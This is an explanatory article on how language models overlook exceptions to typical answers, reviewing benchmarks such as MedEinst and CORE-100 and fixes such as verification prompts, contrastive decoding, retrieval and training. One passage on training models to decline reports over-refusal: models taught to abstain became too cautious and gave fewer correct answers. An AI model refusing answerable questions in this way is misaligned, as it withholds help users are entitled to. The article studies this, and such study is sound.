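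In medicine, one line in a long description often decides the diagnosis. A 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse and low oxygen. He smokes, and both he and a relative have had a collapsed lung before. The likely diagnosis is another collapsed lung. If he had previously had a blood clot in a deep vein instead, and everything else were the same, the intended diagnosis would be a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs.

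This is one of 5,383 pairs in *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar solution when it no longer fits. The researchers started with synthetic patient records covering 49 diseases and had a language model rewrite only the details that separate the two diagnoses in each pair.

They tested 17 systems, of which ten were general models, five were medical models and two had several AI agents working together. Their main measure is the bias trap rate:

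changed cases that get the original diagnosis / pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly.

The rate includes only pairs in which the model got the original case right, so failing to recognise a collapsed lung in the first place does not count as falling into the trap. The rate ranged from 37 to 66% across the 17 systems, six of which appear in the table.

| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Bias trap rate |
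|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% |

GPT-5 correctly diagnosed about 2,920 of the original cases. In the changed versions of these cases, it gave the new correct diagnosis about 850 times, repeated the old one about 1,520 times and gave a third diagnosis about 560 times. Under paired scoring, which counts a case only if the model diagnoses both versions correctly, its score fell from 54.3% to 15.8%, still the highest of the 17 models.

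Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger priors and are therefore more easily trapped. The table gives only limited support for this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have high trap rates, but Baichuan has a higher trap rate and lower accuracy. Each model's rate is also based on different cases. Lingshu-7B's low rate covers only the 15% of original cases it could solve, which may have been the clearest ones.

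MedEinst is also only partly a test of base rates. The researchers selected records in which the two leading diagnoses had almost equal probabilities, so the original diagnosis was not much more common than its rival. In the changed case, the rest of the description, such as the relative's collapsed lung, favours the original diagnosis. The test therefore measures whether a model revises its diagnosis when a decisive detail changes, and it may underestimate errors with patients whose disease is rare.

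The intended answers are open to some doubt. A young smoker with sudden chest pain and a family history of collapsed lungs could well have a collapsed lung himself, regardless of what happened in his leg, and a doctor would order a scan to find out. But four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid, so faulty cases probably don't explain most of the errors.

The checks on the cases suggest that some models could recognise diagnoses they failed to produce. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that the changed case pointed to the new diagnosis. When the same models had to diagnose the patient themselves, they often gave the old diagnosis. Judging a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding one, and a model may likewise confirm a fact it fails to recall.

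### How the models go wrong with the evidence

To see what happened to the decisive detail, the researchers examined the written reasoning of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They sorted the failures into three kinds:

- **Blindness:** the reasoning never mentions the decisive detail. In the example, the model would discuss the chest pain and the relative's collapsed lung but not the clot in the leg.
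- **Underthinking:** the model mentions the detail but settles on the likelier diagnosis without testing it against the evidence.
- **Overthinking:** the model discusses the detail at length but invents a reason why it fits the wrong diagnosis.

Blindness accounted for about 35% of GPT-5's failures, underthinking for 43% and overthinking for 22%. GPT-5 classified these failures itself, and human experts checked only some of the classifications. A detail can also influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning.

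If the figures are roughly right, GPT-5 noted the decisive detail in almost two thirds of its failures and still gave the wrong diagnosis. Pointing out a detail like the clot would help mainly when the model had missed it. In the other cases, the model would still have to work out which diagnosis the detail supports and how much weight it deserves.

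## How can a model be made to check for exceptions before it answers?

A model can miss an exception because it never stored the fact, fails to recall it, or gives it too little weight. These causes have different remedies. A user can change the prompt. Whoever runs the model can change how it picks each word or connect it to a search engine, and the developer can change its training.

### Asking for the facts before the conclusion

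A model can answer "What is Daniel Ceccaldi's native language?" from the surname alone. If the user first asks which films he made and where he was born, the model has to produce details about the man himself. This remedy is meant for facts that the model has stored but does not recall, which thinking also often recovers.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure:

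1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

In one of their examples, ChatGPT is asked for politicians born in New York and wrongly lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg, who both made careers there. These errors closely resemble missed exceptions. Separate questions about where each was born get the right answers, Chicago and Boston, and are enough to correct the errors.

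The researchers gave Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, 56 requests of this kind. Only about 17% of the people in its drafts belonged on the list, yet it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. The best version of the procedure removed 77% of the wrong names, but also 36% of the right ones. This raised the share of right names from about 17% to 36%, so most of the remaining names were still wrong.

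When the model answered the checking questions with its draft still in the conversation, it tended to repeat the draft's errors, and only 29% of the final names were right. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were right with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. That difference is small for a test with 55 lists, but the researchers also saw ChatGPT agree with statements in yes/no questions whether they were true or not. A check on Ceccaldi's birthplace should therefore go in a new conversation and ask "Where was he born?" instead of "Was he born in Italy?"

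Chain-of-Verification uses the same model to write the draft and check it, so a model that strongly favors the typical answer can miss the exception both times. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm a wrong answer when it has no outside information to draw on.

*PROVE* (2026) offers some evidence that models are worse at checking their own answers than other models' answers. Four models checked their own and each other's answers to questions about medical images. The score is the chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across all four, the score was 0.821 for other models' answers and 0.726 for a model's own. GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, but the other three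 scored about 0.65. A second model is therefore a better checker, although two models trained on similar text could well both believe that a Ceccaldi must be Italian.

### Asking whether the case is an exception

A user can also ask the model if it sees any reason the usual answer might be wrong in this case. This should help most when the exception is in the model's weights or the prompt but has too little influence on the answer.

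The evidence that asking about exceptions helps is indirect. A warning about unrealistic counts helped slightly with altered pictures, and an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge helped with counting but barely with ciphers. Neither experiment required the model to recall details about a named person. Asking for an exception may also lead the model to supply one that doesn't exist.

### Examples that hide what the model knows

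Users often put a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model what they want. These examples can make the answer worse when it depends on something the model already knows.

*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 problems that require a textbook formula. In one, the model is given a few temperature readings from a cooling object and has to predict when it will reach 30°C. This requires recalling Newton's law of cooling, working out the cooling rate and the temperature of the surroundings, and then calculating the time. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the problems alone, then with ten examples that showed inputs and correct outputs but no working. The examples were generated with the same formula the model had to recall, so they were consistent with it.

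The experiments also tested several ways to protect the model's knowledge while keeping the examples. The last two columns show the results when the model had to state the formula before seeing the examples, and when it had to check its answer by rederiving it from first principles.

| Field | No examples | Ten examples | Formula stated first | Answer checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
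| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 52.9% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 72.5% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 46.3% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.4% |

In economics, GPT-5.2 used the formula in every trial without examples and in 80% of trials with them, relying at least partly on the examples in the rest. When asked for the consumer surplus in a market with two competing firms, it derived the quantity sold correctly but then estimated the surplus from the two nearest examples, and got 1,544.8 instead of 1,481.5. In geoscience the examples helped, largely because the model had been applying the right formulas with the wrong conventions, and the examples showed the correct conventions.

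Switching away from the formula explains only about half of the drop in economics. Accuracy also fell, from 88.3% to 78.2%, in the trials where GPT-5.2 still used the formula. The size of the overall drop depends heavily on a few of the 12 problems, and shrinks from 15.7 to 9.2 points without the two most extreme. But the direction is fairly certain, because examples also lowered the economics scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 by 6 to 10 points.

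The last column shows that verification can lower scores, as GPT-5.2 did worse when asked to check its answer than with the examples alone in every field except geoscience. Each prompt had only 20 trials per problem, but the fall in biology from 72.5% to 46.3% is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.2 could see the examples and its first answer while checking, unlike in the best-performing version of Chain-of-Verification.

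These problems are all numerical, so the result may not carry over to facts about people. But ten examples in which an actor has an Italian surname and the answer is "Italian" would show the model that the surname determines the answer. A prompt can omit such examples without loss unless the model needs them to understand the format.

### Subtracting the default answer

The methods so far change what the model reads. Another option is to change decoding, the step at which a program turns the model's probabilities into a choice of words. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common settings discard the least likely tokens, which may include the right answer to a question about a rare fact. Keeping those tokens would let the right answer appear occasionally, but the typical answer would still appear far more often.

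Contrastive decoding goes further. It runs the model on two versions of a prompt and marks down the answers that would have been likely anyway. Zhang and colleagues, the team behind the law of knowledge overshadowing, designed a version called CoDA for prompts in which one distinctive word gets too little weight. For "A famous singer in North Korea is", it works as follows:

1. **Mask a word.** CoDA removes "singer" from the prompt. It has no way of knowing beforehand which word the model is neglecting, so it tries several and uses the changes in probability to decide.
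2. **Compare the two sets of probabilities.** CoDA runs the model with and without the word. It considers only answers that are at least 1% as likely as the top answer to the full prompt.
3. **Subtract the default.** Each remaining answer gets the score

log (probability with the word) − log (probability without the word).

Suppose the model gives these probabilities, and treat each name as a single token:

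| Answer | With "singer" | Without "singer" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong Un | 0.30 | 0.40 | log 0.75 = −0.29 |
| A North Korean singer | 0.10 | 0.02 | log 5 = 1.61 |

Ordinary decoding would output Kim Jong Un, an answer three times as likely as the singer. CoDA outputs the singer, because the word "singer" makes that answer five times as likely and makes Kim Jong Un less likely.

Without the 1% rule in the second step, a nonsense word whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 would score log 10 and beat both names. The rule excludes it because 0.001 is below the cut-off, which is 0.003 here. Some answers pass the cut-off with the full prompt but not with the masked one. Their ratios would be unreliable, so CoDA instead subtracts a fixed amount from them, based on the answers that the masked word made less likely.

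Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on three collections. MemoTrap contains instructions that clash with memorised text, such as a request to end a well-known proverb with a different word. NQ-Swap contains documents in which the right name has been replaced with another, and the model is supposed to follow the document. The third collection is their own set of overshadowed facts. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers without and with CoDA.

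| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap (proverbs) | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| Overshadowing (facts about time) | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| Overshadowing (synthetic statements) | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |

The paper's headline gains are 13.1 points on one part of MemoTrap and 18.3 on NQ-Swap, both with Llama 2, and 27.9 on overshadowing with Mistral. On the other three parts of MemoTrap, Llama 2 gained 5.5 to 8.7 points. Both models date from 2023, so it is unclear how much CoDA would improve a current one.

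CoDA did better than every alternative tested, including step-by-step reasoning and asking the model to reflect on its answer. Another alternative had the model produce several answers and choose the one most consistent with the rest. It scored below ordinary decoding in 9 of 14 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this method reinforces the popular answer, as one would expect if that answer appears in most of the attempts.

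### Where subtraction goes wrong

CoDA would probably make the answer about Ceccaldi worse, because his name is both the only distinctive part of the question and the source of the default answer. Suppose "Italian" has a probability of 0.60 with the name and 0.05 without it, while "French" has 0.30 and 0.15. The scores are then log 12 for "Italian" and log 2 for "French", so "Italian" goes from twice as likely as "French" to six times as likely.

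Subtraction makes more sense if the prompt includes his biography. Masking the sentence that says he was born in Meaux leaves the surname in place, so including that sentence should make "French" more likely and "Italian" less likely.

Several related methods do something similar by comparing the model's probabilities with and without a whole document. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested four of them, though not CoDA. The oldest, context-aware decoding or CAD, used the score

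2 × log (probability with the document) − log (probability without it).

With the invented figures for North Korea, CAD would also favor the singer, but by 2.2 to 1 instead of CoDA's 6.7 to 1, because CAD still gives some weight to each answer's probability under the full prompt.

CAD did badly even where it should have helped, when the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, as with a documented exception. Qwen2.5-7B got 89.5% of these cases exactly right with ordinary decoding and 25.8% with CAD. CAD also lowered accuracy in the other three models. Some of the errors were in the wording of the answers. Strong subtraction made Qwen stop too early, so that "Greenland shark" became "Greenland", and made Llama 3 8B keep copying from the document after it had given the right answer.

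When the document was wrong and the model's memory was right, all four methods kept the right answer less than 3.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues propose a method that subtracts the default only if the document makes the model more confident in its top choice. Otherwise, it moves back towards the answer from memory. This method kept the right answer 16 to 33% of the time. It mainly helps models resist wrong documents. When the document was correct and contradicted the model's memory, the method was slightly less accurate than ordinary decoding in three of the four models.

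These methods also need the probabilities of many possible next words, so they can't be used through a chat service that returns only text. They at least double the computation, and CoDA runs the model again for every word it tries to mask.

### Looking the fact up

A document can supply a fact that the model never stored or cannot recall. But looking everything up takes time, and an irrelevant document can mislead the model. Along with their PopQA questions, Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed a system that searches only when the subject's popularity falls below a threshold and otherwise lets the model answer from memory. They chose a separate threshold for each kind of question.

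Later results show why such a rule can help and when it stops helping. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CoDA, gave GPT-3.5 questions from PopQA along with documents found by different search methods. BM25, an older method, matches the words in the question. Contriever, a dense retriever, turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are similar to the question's. RPDR is the researchers' improved version of Contriever. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the recorded one.

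| Source of documents | Rare subjects | Less common subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 36.4 | 50.3 |
| BM25 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Contriever | 29.7 | 41.5 | 52.7 |
| RPDR | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.1 |

Documents retrieved with BM25 improved answers about rare subjects but made answers about the others worse, so searching only for subjects below a popularity threshold would have raised accuracy. When RPDR retrieved the documents, they helped in all three groups of subjects, so the main remaining reason to skip the search is to save time.

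A popularity trigger also misses exceptions about famous people. Michael Bloomberg is very well known, so the system would let the model answer from memory, and the model might wrongly give New York as his birthplace. Popularity helps predict whether the model has learned about a subject, but not whether the usual answer is wrong.

### Why search fails for rare names

A search engine can have defaults too. When the retriever Contriever searched for the birthplace of John XIX, an eleventh-century pope, its top result was a page about John X of Antioch, a living patriarch. It had seen few examples of either name in training and mostly matched the common part, "John". A search for Ceccaldi could similarly return a page about an Italian with a similar surname, which would give the model a document that supports its default.

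RPDR tries to teach the retriever these small differences. The researchers generated about 86,000 questions about little-read Wikipedia subjects. They converted each question to numbers with Contriever and had a second model reconstruct the text from the numbers. They kept a question for training if the reconstruction was accurate, because the numbers had evidently preserved the rare name. They trained Contriever on about 22,000 of these questions.

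For rare subjects in PopQA, the share of questions with the right answer in the top ten passages rose from 52.3% to 74.5%. With BM25, the share was 62.6%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen questions about rare subjects raised the share to 66.8%, so the way the questions were selected accounts for about a third of the improvement. These figures are slightly too high, because a passage counts as a success if it contains the answer, even if it is about someone else.

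The gain was smaller on a second collection, EntityQuestions, where GPT-3.5 answered 36.4% of the questions about rare subjects correctly with RPDR and 35.9% with BM25. RPDR still struggled with unusually spelled names, such as Ernő Noskó. Such names accounted for 72% of the 50 failures the researchers examined, and word matching works better for them. A small classifier that chose between BM25 and RPDR for each question raised the PopQA figure to 79.1%.

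A model can be given the right page and still answer incorrectly. Even with RPDR, GPT-3.5 correctly answered well under half of the questions about rare subjects, although the top ten passages usually contained the answer.

### Teaching the fact in many forms

A developer can try to help a model recall exceptional facts more reliably. The obvious method is up-weighting, or showing the model the relevant text more often during training. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) compared this repetition with several ways of rewriting the text.

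In the researchers' own method, Active Reading, a model first proposes ways to study a document, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a person to related people or writing quiz questions. It then applies each one to produce new training text. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 obscure questions, using about four billion words for each method, and then asked it the questions without showing it the pages.

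| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| The original pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The same model scored 65.9% without extra training when it had the right page in the prompt. So Active Reading made the facts about as accessible as having the page in the prompt did, at least for short questions. On questions about company finances, having the document in the prompt still worked much better than Active Reading.

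Varied training also helps a model apply facts as well as recite them. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), the gap between reciting facts and applying them was 27.4 percentage points after training on repeated statements, but 5.4 points after training on 24 different recall questions and paraphrases. This fits the finding of Calderon and colleagues that recall gets harder when a question differs from the text the model learned the fact from.

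The method needs a lot of text, four billion words for a few thousand questions. Also, when Lin and colleagues added more Wikipedia pages to the training set, the model recalled less about the original ones. They largely solved this by letting the weights change faster and mixing in much more ordinary text. They then generated a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.1 405B on obscure facts.

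None of these tests separates exceptions from other rare facts, and the difference could matter. Rewriting every Wikipedia biography equally often would strengthen Ceccaldi's record, but it would also strengthen the records of all the Italians with similar names. The ratio between them would stay the same, and that ratio is decisive under the law of knowledge overshadowing. Adding extra versions of the exceptions would change the ratio, but the ordinary cases have to stay in the mixture, because in the LECAT experiments a model trained on exceptions alone failed to learn the rule. Someone should also check the rewritten text, since a model that assumes Ceccaldi is Italian could write that mistake into its own training data.

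### Teaching the model to decline

When a model cannot recall the exception, "I don't know" is better than confidently giving the typical answer. The simplest way to teach this is to find questions the model gets wrong and train it to decline them, but this tends to make models too cautious. Before this training, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, answered 77.0% of a set of trivia questions correctly and 22.0% wrongly. Afterward, its wrong answers fell to 6.9%, but its correct answers also fell, to 64.3%.

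In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) achieved a better balance by training the model to check its own answers. Their method, VeriFY, teaches a model to answer a question, write and answer a related checking question, then answer the original question again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, the model declines to answer. The training examples can contain false statements, so the researchers excluded those statements from the text the model was trained to reproduce.

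VeriFY greatly reduced wrong answers with a modest loss of correct ones, and the model needs no search engine. With VeriFY, Gemma-2-9B gave 9.7% wrong answers and 74.3% correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 32.2% to 9.8%, and its correct answers fell from 67.1% to 60.9%.

VeriFY probably catches missed exceptions less often than any other kind of error. It relies on wrong answers being unstable, but a default based on a name can be very stable, as GPT-2 XL's answers about invented people were. The training data make this weakness worse. Altinisik and colleagues kept an example only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed. They discarded every case in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice, so VeriFY doesn't train a model on the kind of error that a stable default produces.

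A better rule for exceptions would depend on the evidence behind an answer rather than on how stable the answer is. If the model can state only Ceccaldi's name, it should say that the name suggests Italian but that it does not know the answer.

### A procedure for the Ceccaldi question

A user with a chatbot and a search engine can combine several of these methods. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, on other kinds of questions, but the full sequence is a proposal.

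| Step | For Ceccaldi | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask open questions about the person in a new conversation, without examples | "Which films did Daniel Ceccaldi make? Where was he born?" | Tested: separate, open questions worked best in Chain-of-Verification. The harm from examples has been shown only for numerical problems |
| 2. Ask what the default is and what might count against it | "What does his surname suggest, and does anything known about him point elsewhere?" | Only reasonable; a general warning helped slightly with altered pictures |
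| 3. Search for the full name, however famous the person is | Search for "Daniel Ceccaldi" with a method that matches words | Tested for rare subjects; searching for famous ones as well is only reasonable |
| 4. Check that the page is about the right person | Look for the actor, not someone else called Ceccaldi | Only reasonable, but retrievers do confuse similar names |
| 5. Give the model the page and ask for the answer with the sentence that supports it | "Born in Meaux" supports French, while the surname alone supports nothing | Tested in part: models usually adopt a plainly stated fact about an obscure subject. Asking for the sentence is only reasonable |
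| 6. Have a different model compare the answer with the page | The second model sees the page and the answer | Tested on medical images, without a page to compare |
| 7. Decline if the name is the only evidence | "The surname suggests Italian, but I have found nothing about him" | Training models to decline has been tested; this rule is only reasonable |

The third step matters most if the model never stored Ceccaldi's nationality, while the first matters most if it stored the fact but does not recall it. The second and fifth steps are for a model that has the fact available but still tends to answer based on the surname.

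The full procedure takes a search and several runs of at least one model, which is too much for most questions. It is easier to justify when the category has a strong default and a mistake would have serious consequences, as with a drug that is safe for nearly everyone or a contract with one unusual clause. Anyone who adopts it should also use paired scoring and test it on a question about an Italian actor with a similar surname.

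## Do fixes make models see exceptions that are not there?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there.

Later that month, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single run, 42 chose "walk". When each model answered ten more times, five chose "drive" every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, only 71.5% chose "drive".

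Some of the right answers came with reasons that had nothing to do with the car. Two models from the search company Perplexity answered "drive" on the first run because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats, one of the two gave the same argument every time but concluded "walk".

A model could also pass the car-wash question by recommending "drive" for every short trip, including a trip to a coffee shop. If a new prompt or training method raises the score on that question, the model may have learned to notice the exception, or it may just recommend driving more often.

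### Scoring both versions of the question

CORE-100, a benchmark from July 2026, uses paired scoring to separate these possibilities. It has 100 everyday decisions, each in two versions. In the exceptional version, an unstated requirement rules out the default answer. In the other, a small edit removes that requirement, so the default answer is right. For example, a pair might ask whether to walk or drive to a drive-through window, and then to an ordinary counter.

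Two figures describe a model's behaviour:

- pA is how often it gives the exceptional answer when the requirement applies.
- pR is how often it gives the same answer after the edit has removed the requirement.

The difference between them is the model's selectivity, S = pA − pR. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the two versions:

(pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A model that always answers "walk" gets the same scores. GPT-5.4 had pA = 0.92 and pR = 0.31, so S = 0.61 and its balanced accuracy was 0.805. On a test with only the exceptional versions, it would have scored 92%.

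The pairs needed careful checking because a badly edited question can leave the requirement in place. Five people chose an action for each version. The developers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on each version and two auditors found that only the intended fact had changed. They started with 141 candidate pairs and ended with 100.

Ten models then answered every version seven times.

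| | Exceptional versions right | Ordinary versions right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 0.94 |
| *People* | *96.5%* | *90.2%* | *0.93* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 80.8% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 75.1% | 0.83 |
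| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 76.3% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 0.71 |

The figure for people is somewhat too high, because the same ratings decided which pairs to keep.

Paired scoring changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 is first on the exceptional versions but fourth on balanced accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 moves from fifth to second. All ten models did worse on the ordinary versions, which matters more than the exact order because several of the gaps between models are small.

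The models applied exceptions that did not exist even before anyone tried to fix them. Judged by its most frequent answer to each version, GPT-5.4 got both versions right in 63 pairs, gave the exceptional answer to both in 29, and gave the default answer to both in 8. By the same measure, every model wrongly applied the exception more often than it missed it.

That result may not extend to ordinary conversations. The raters made more errors on the ordinary versions than on the exceptional ones (9.8% against 3.5%), so the ordinary versions may be less clear-cut. The car-wash question was also famous by July, and a model that has learned to treat "walk or drive?" as a trick question would do well on the exceptional version and badly on the ordinary one. On ContextAdapt, the test of written rules, models by contrast missed more exceptions than they invented.

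### A requirement that only shifts the balance

The developers of CORE-100 also measured how much the hidden requirement counts against the short distance. They took seven open models and calculated

s = log (probability of "walk") − log (probability of "drive").

The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a car wash and once for a coffee shop, which does not require the car. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. A positive s means the model favours walking.

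In most models, the car-wash curve looked like the coffee-shop curve shifted down. If these models had taken into account that the car has to be at the car wash, s would have been negative at every distance. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for car wash at 10 m | Switches to "drive" for coffee | Switches to "drive" for car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
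| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | Not within 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

In Qwen3-32B, the requirement lowered the odds in favour of walking 10 metres from about 4,400:1 to about 130:1. That is a large drop, but the requirement should have ruled out walking.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to prefer "drive" in all six wordings of the original car-wash question; none of the others preferred it in the original question. But the requirement moved its score by only 3.0 at 10 metres, less than in either Qwen model in the table. It got the answer right because it had hardly any preference for walking to begin with. Someone who tested only the car-wash question would have attributed the correct answer to the requirement.

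The downward shift is only roughly constant. Correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 show that the two curves have similar shapes, but they don't measure whether the gap between the curves stays the same. In Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres and averaged 4.9 over all distances.

The models gave more weight to other requirements. When a cheaper shop could not provide the service, five of six models chose the more expensive one at every price difference up to $500. Four of the six never chose to carry a very heavy purchase home, however short the walk.

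### Which requirements are hardest to notice

CORE-100 grew out of HOB, a set of 500 prompts that the same researchers gave to 14 models. HOB sorts the unstated requirements into five families. The percentages are average accuracy on the exceptional cases.

| What the default answer overlooks | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
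| A step or opening time | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| What a business offers | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| What is physically possible | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A condition that is not met | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

In CORE-100, the hardest family was again the one where something had to be at the destination. Models gave the exceptional answer 73% of the time in that family and 92 to nearly 100% of the time in the others. GPT-5.4 gave it 47% of the time in the hardest family, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every case right. Over-application was about equally common in all five families.

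The strength of the misleading detail also affected accuracy. In 19 of HOB's scenarios, the researchers varied how near, cheap or quick the tempting option was. Average accuracy was 70.0% when the temptation was strong and 84.3% when it was weak.

HOB is a less reliable measure of over-application than CORE-100. One version of its car-wash question asks about washing a car before a road trip, and the other asks about picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday, so the versions differ in much more than the requirement. Only 4 of 100 such pairs would have met CORE-100's limits on length and similarity.

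*BrainBench*, in which this kind of puzzle is among the hardest, has no ordinary versions of its puzzles. A model that had learned to reject every obvious answer could therefore do well on it without being any better at telling exceptions from ordinary cases. The eight models tested scored between 39.7% and 80.3% on its 100 puzzles. Thinking raised the average score by about 3 points in the two models tested with and without it, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score on puzzles about negation and exceptions by 13.3 points. That category has only five puzzles, so one of them could account for the drop.

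### A prompt that worked until it got company

The best-known fix for the car-wash question came from an interview-coaching program. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) investigated why the program answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk". The program's prompt used STAR, a method for answering interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

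Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of six prompts, with the distance set to 100 metres.

| Prompt | "Drive" |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0% |
| With the role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 95% |
| All of these plus retrieved background | 100% |

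Facts about the car helped much less than having to state the task. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful STAR answers, and as getting the person there in the three failures. A general preference for driving would not explain this difference in wording, so the wording is better evidence than the score alone. But it comes from one question, and Jo did not ask about a trip for which walking was right.

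In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the short STAR prompt, which is about ten lines long. The model answered "drive" in all 20 trials and in all 100 of a second round. Jo then used the coaching program's real prompt, which contained the same STAR instructions but had grown to more than 60 lines. With one user profile the model never answered "drive", and with another it did so in 6 of 20 trials.

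Jo blames instructions that made the model give its conclusion first, such as an instruction to lead with specifics. One response began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, reached the requirement that the car be there, and ended by recommending driving. Reasoning that comes after an answer cannot change it, which was also the problem for the small Qwen3 models that named a river before giving its length.

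The explanation is plausible but untested. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate, keep most answers to 30 to 60 words and use exact figures from a career history. Any of these could have contributed, and Jo did not remove them one at a time. The second study also did not test Sonnet 4.6 on the question without STAR, so it does not show how much of the 100% was due to the prompt and how much to the newer model. It does show that a score from a short test prompt may be a poor guide to how the same instructions perform inside a real product.

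### The fixes under paired scoring

CORE-100's developers tested three similar prompts on both versions of every question. One asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be achieved, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. They tested each prompt on four models, for a total of 12 comparisons, all specified in advance.

Only one comparison showed a reliable improvement in selectivity after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's already high selectivity by 0.041. Six of the 12 estimated changes in selectivity were negative.

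When GPT-5.4 listed the necessary conditions, pA rose by 0.004 but pR rose by 0.049, so its selectivity fell by about 0.044. A test with only exceptional cases would have shown a tiny gain instead.

A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. The researchers kept it out of the 12 comparisons because it hints at the difference between the two versions. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 answered as if the resource or place really were unavailable. Its pR rose by 0.31 and its pA stayed almost unchanged, so selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

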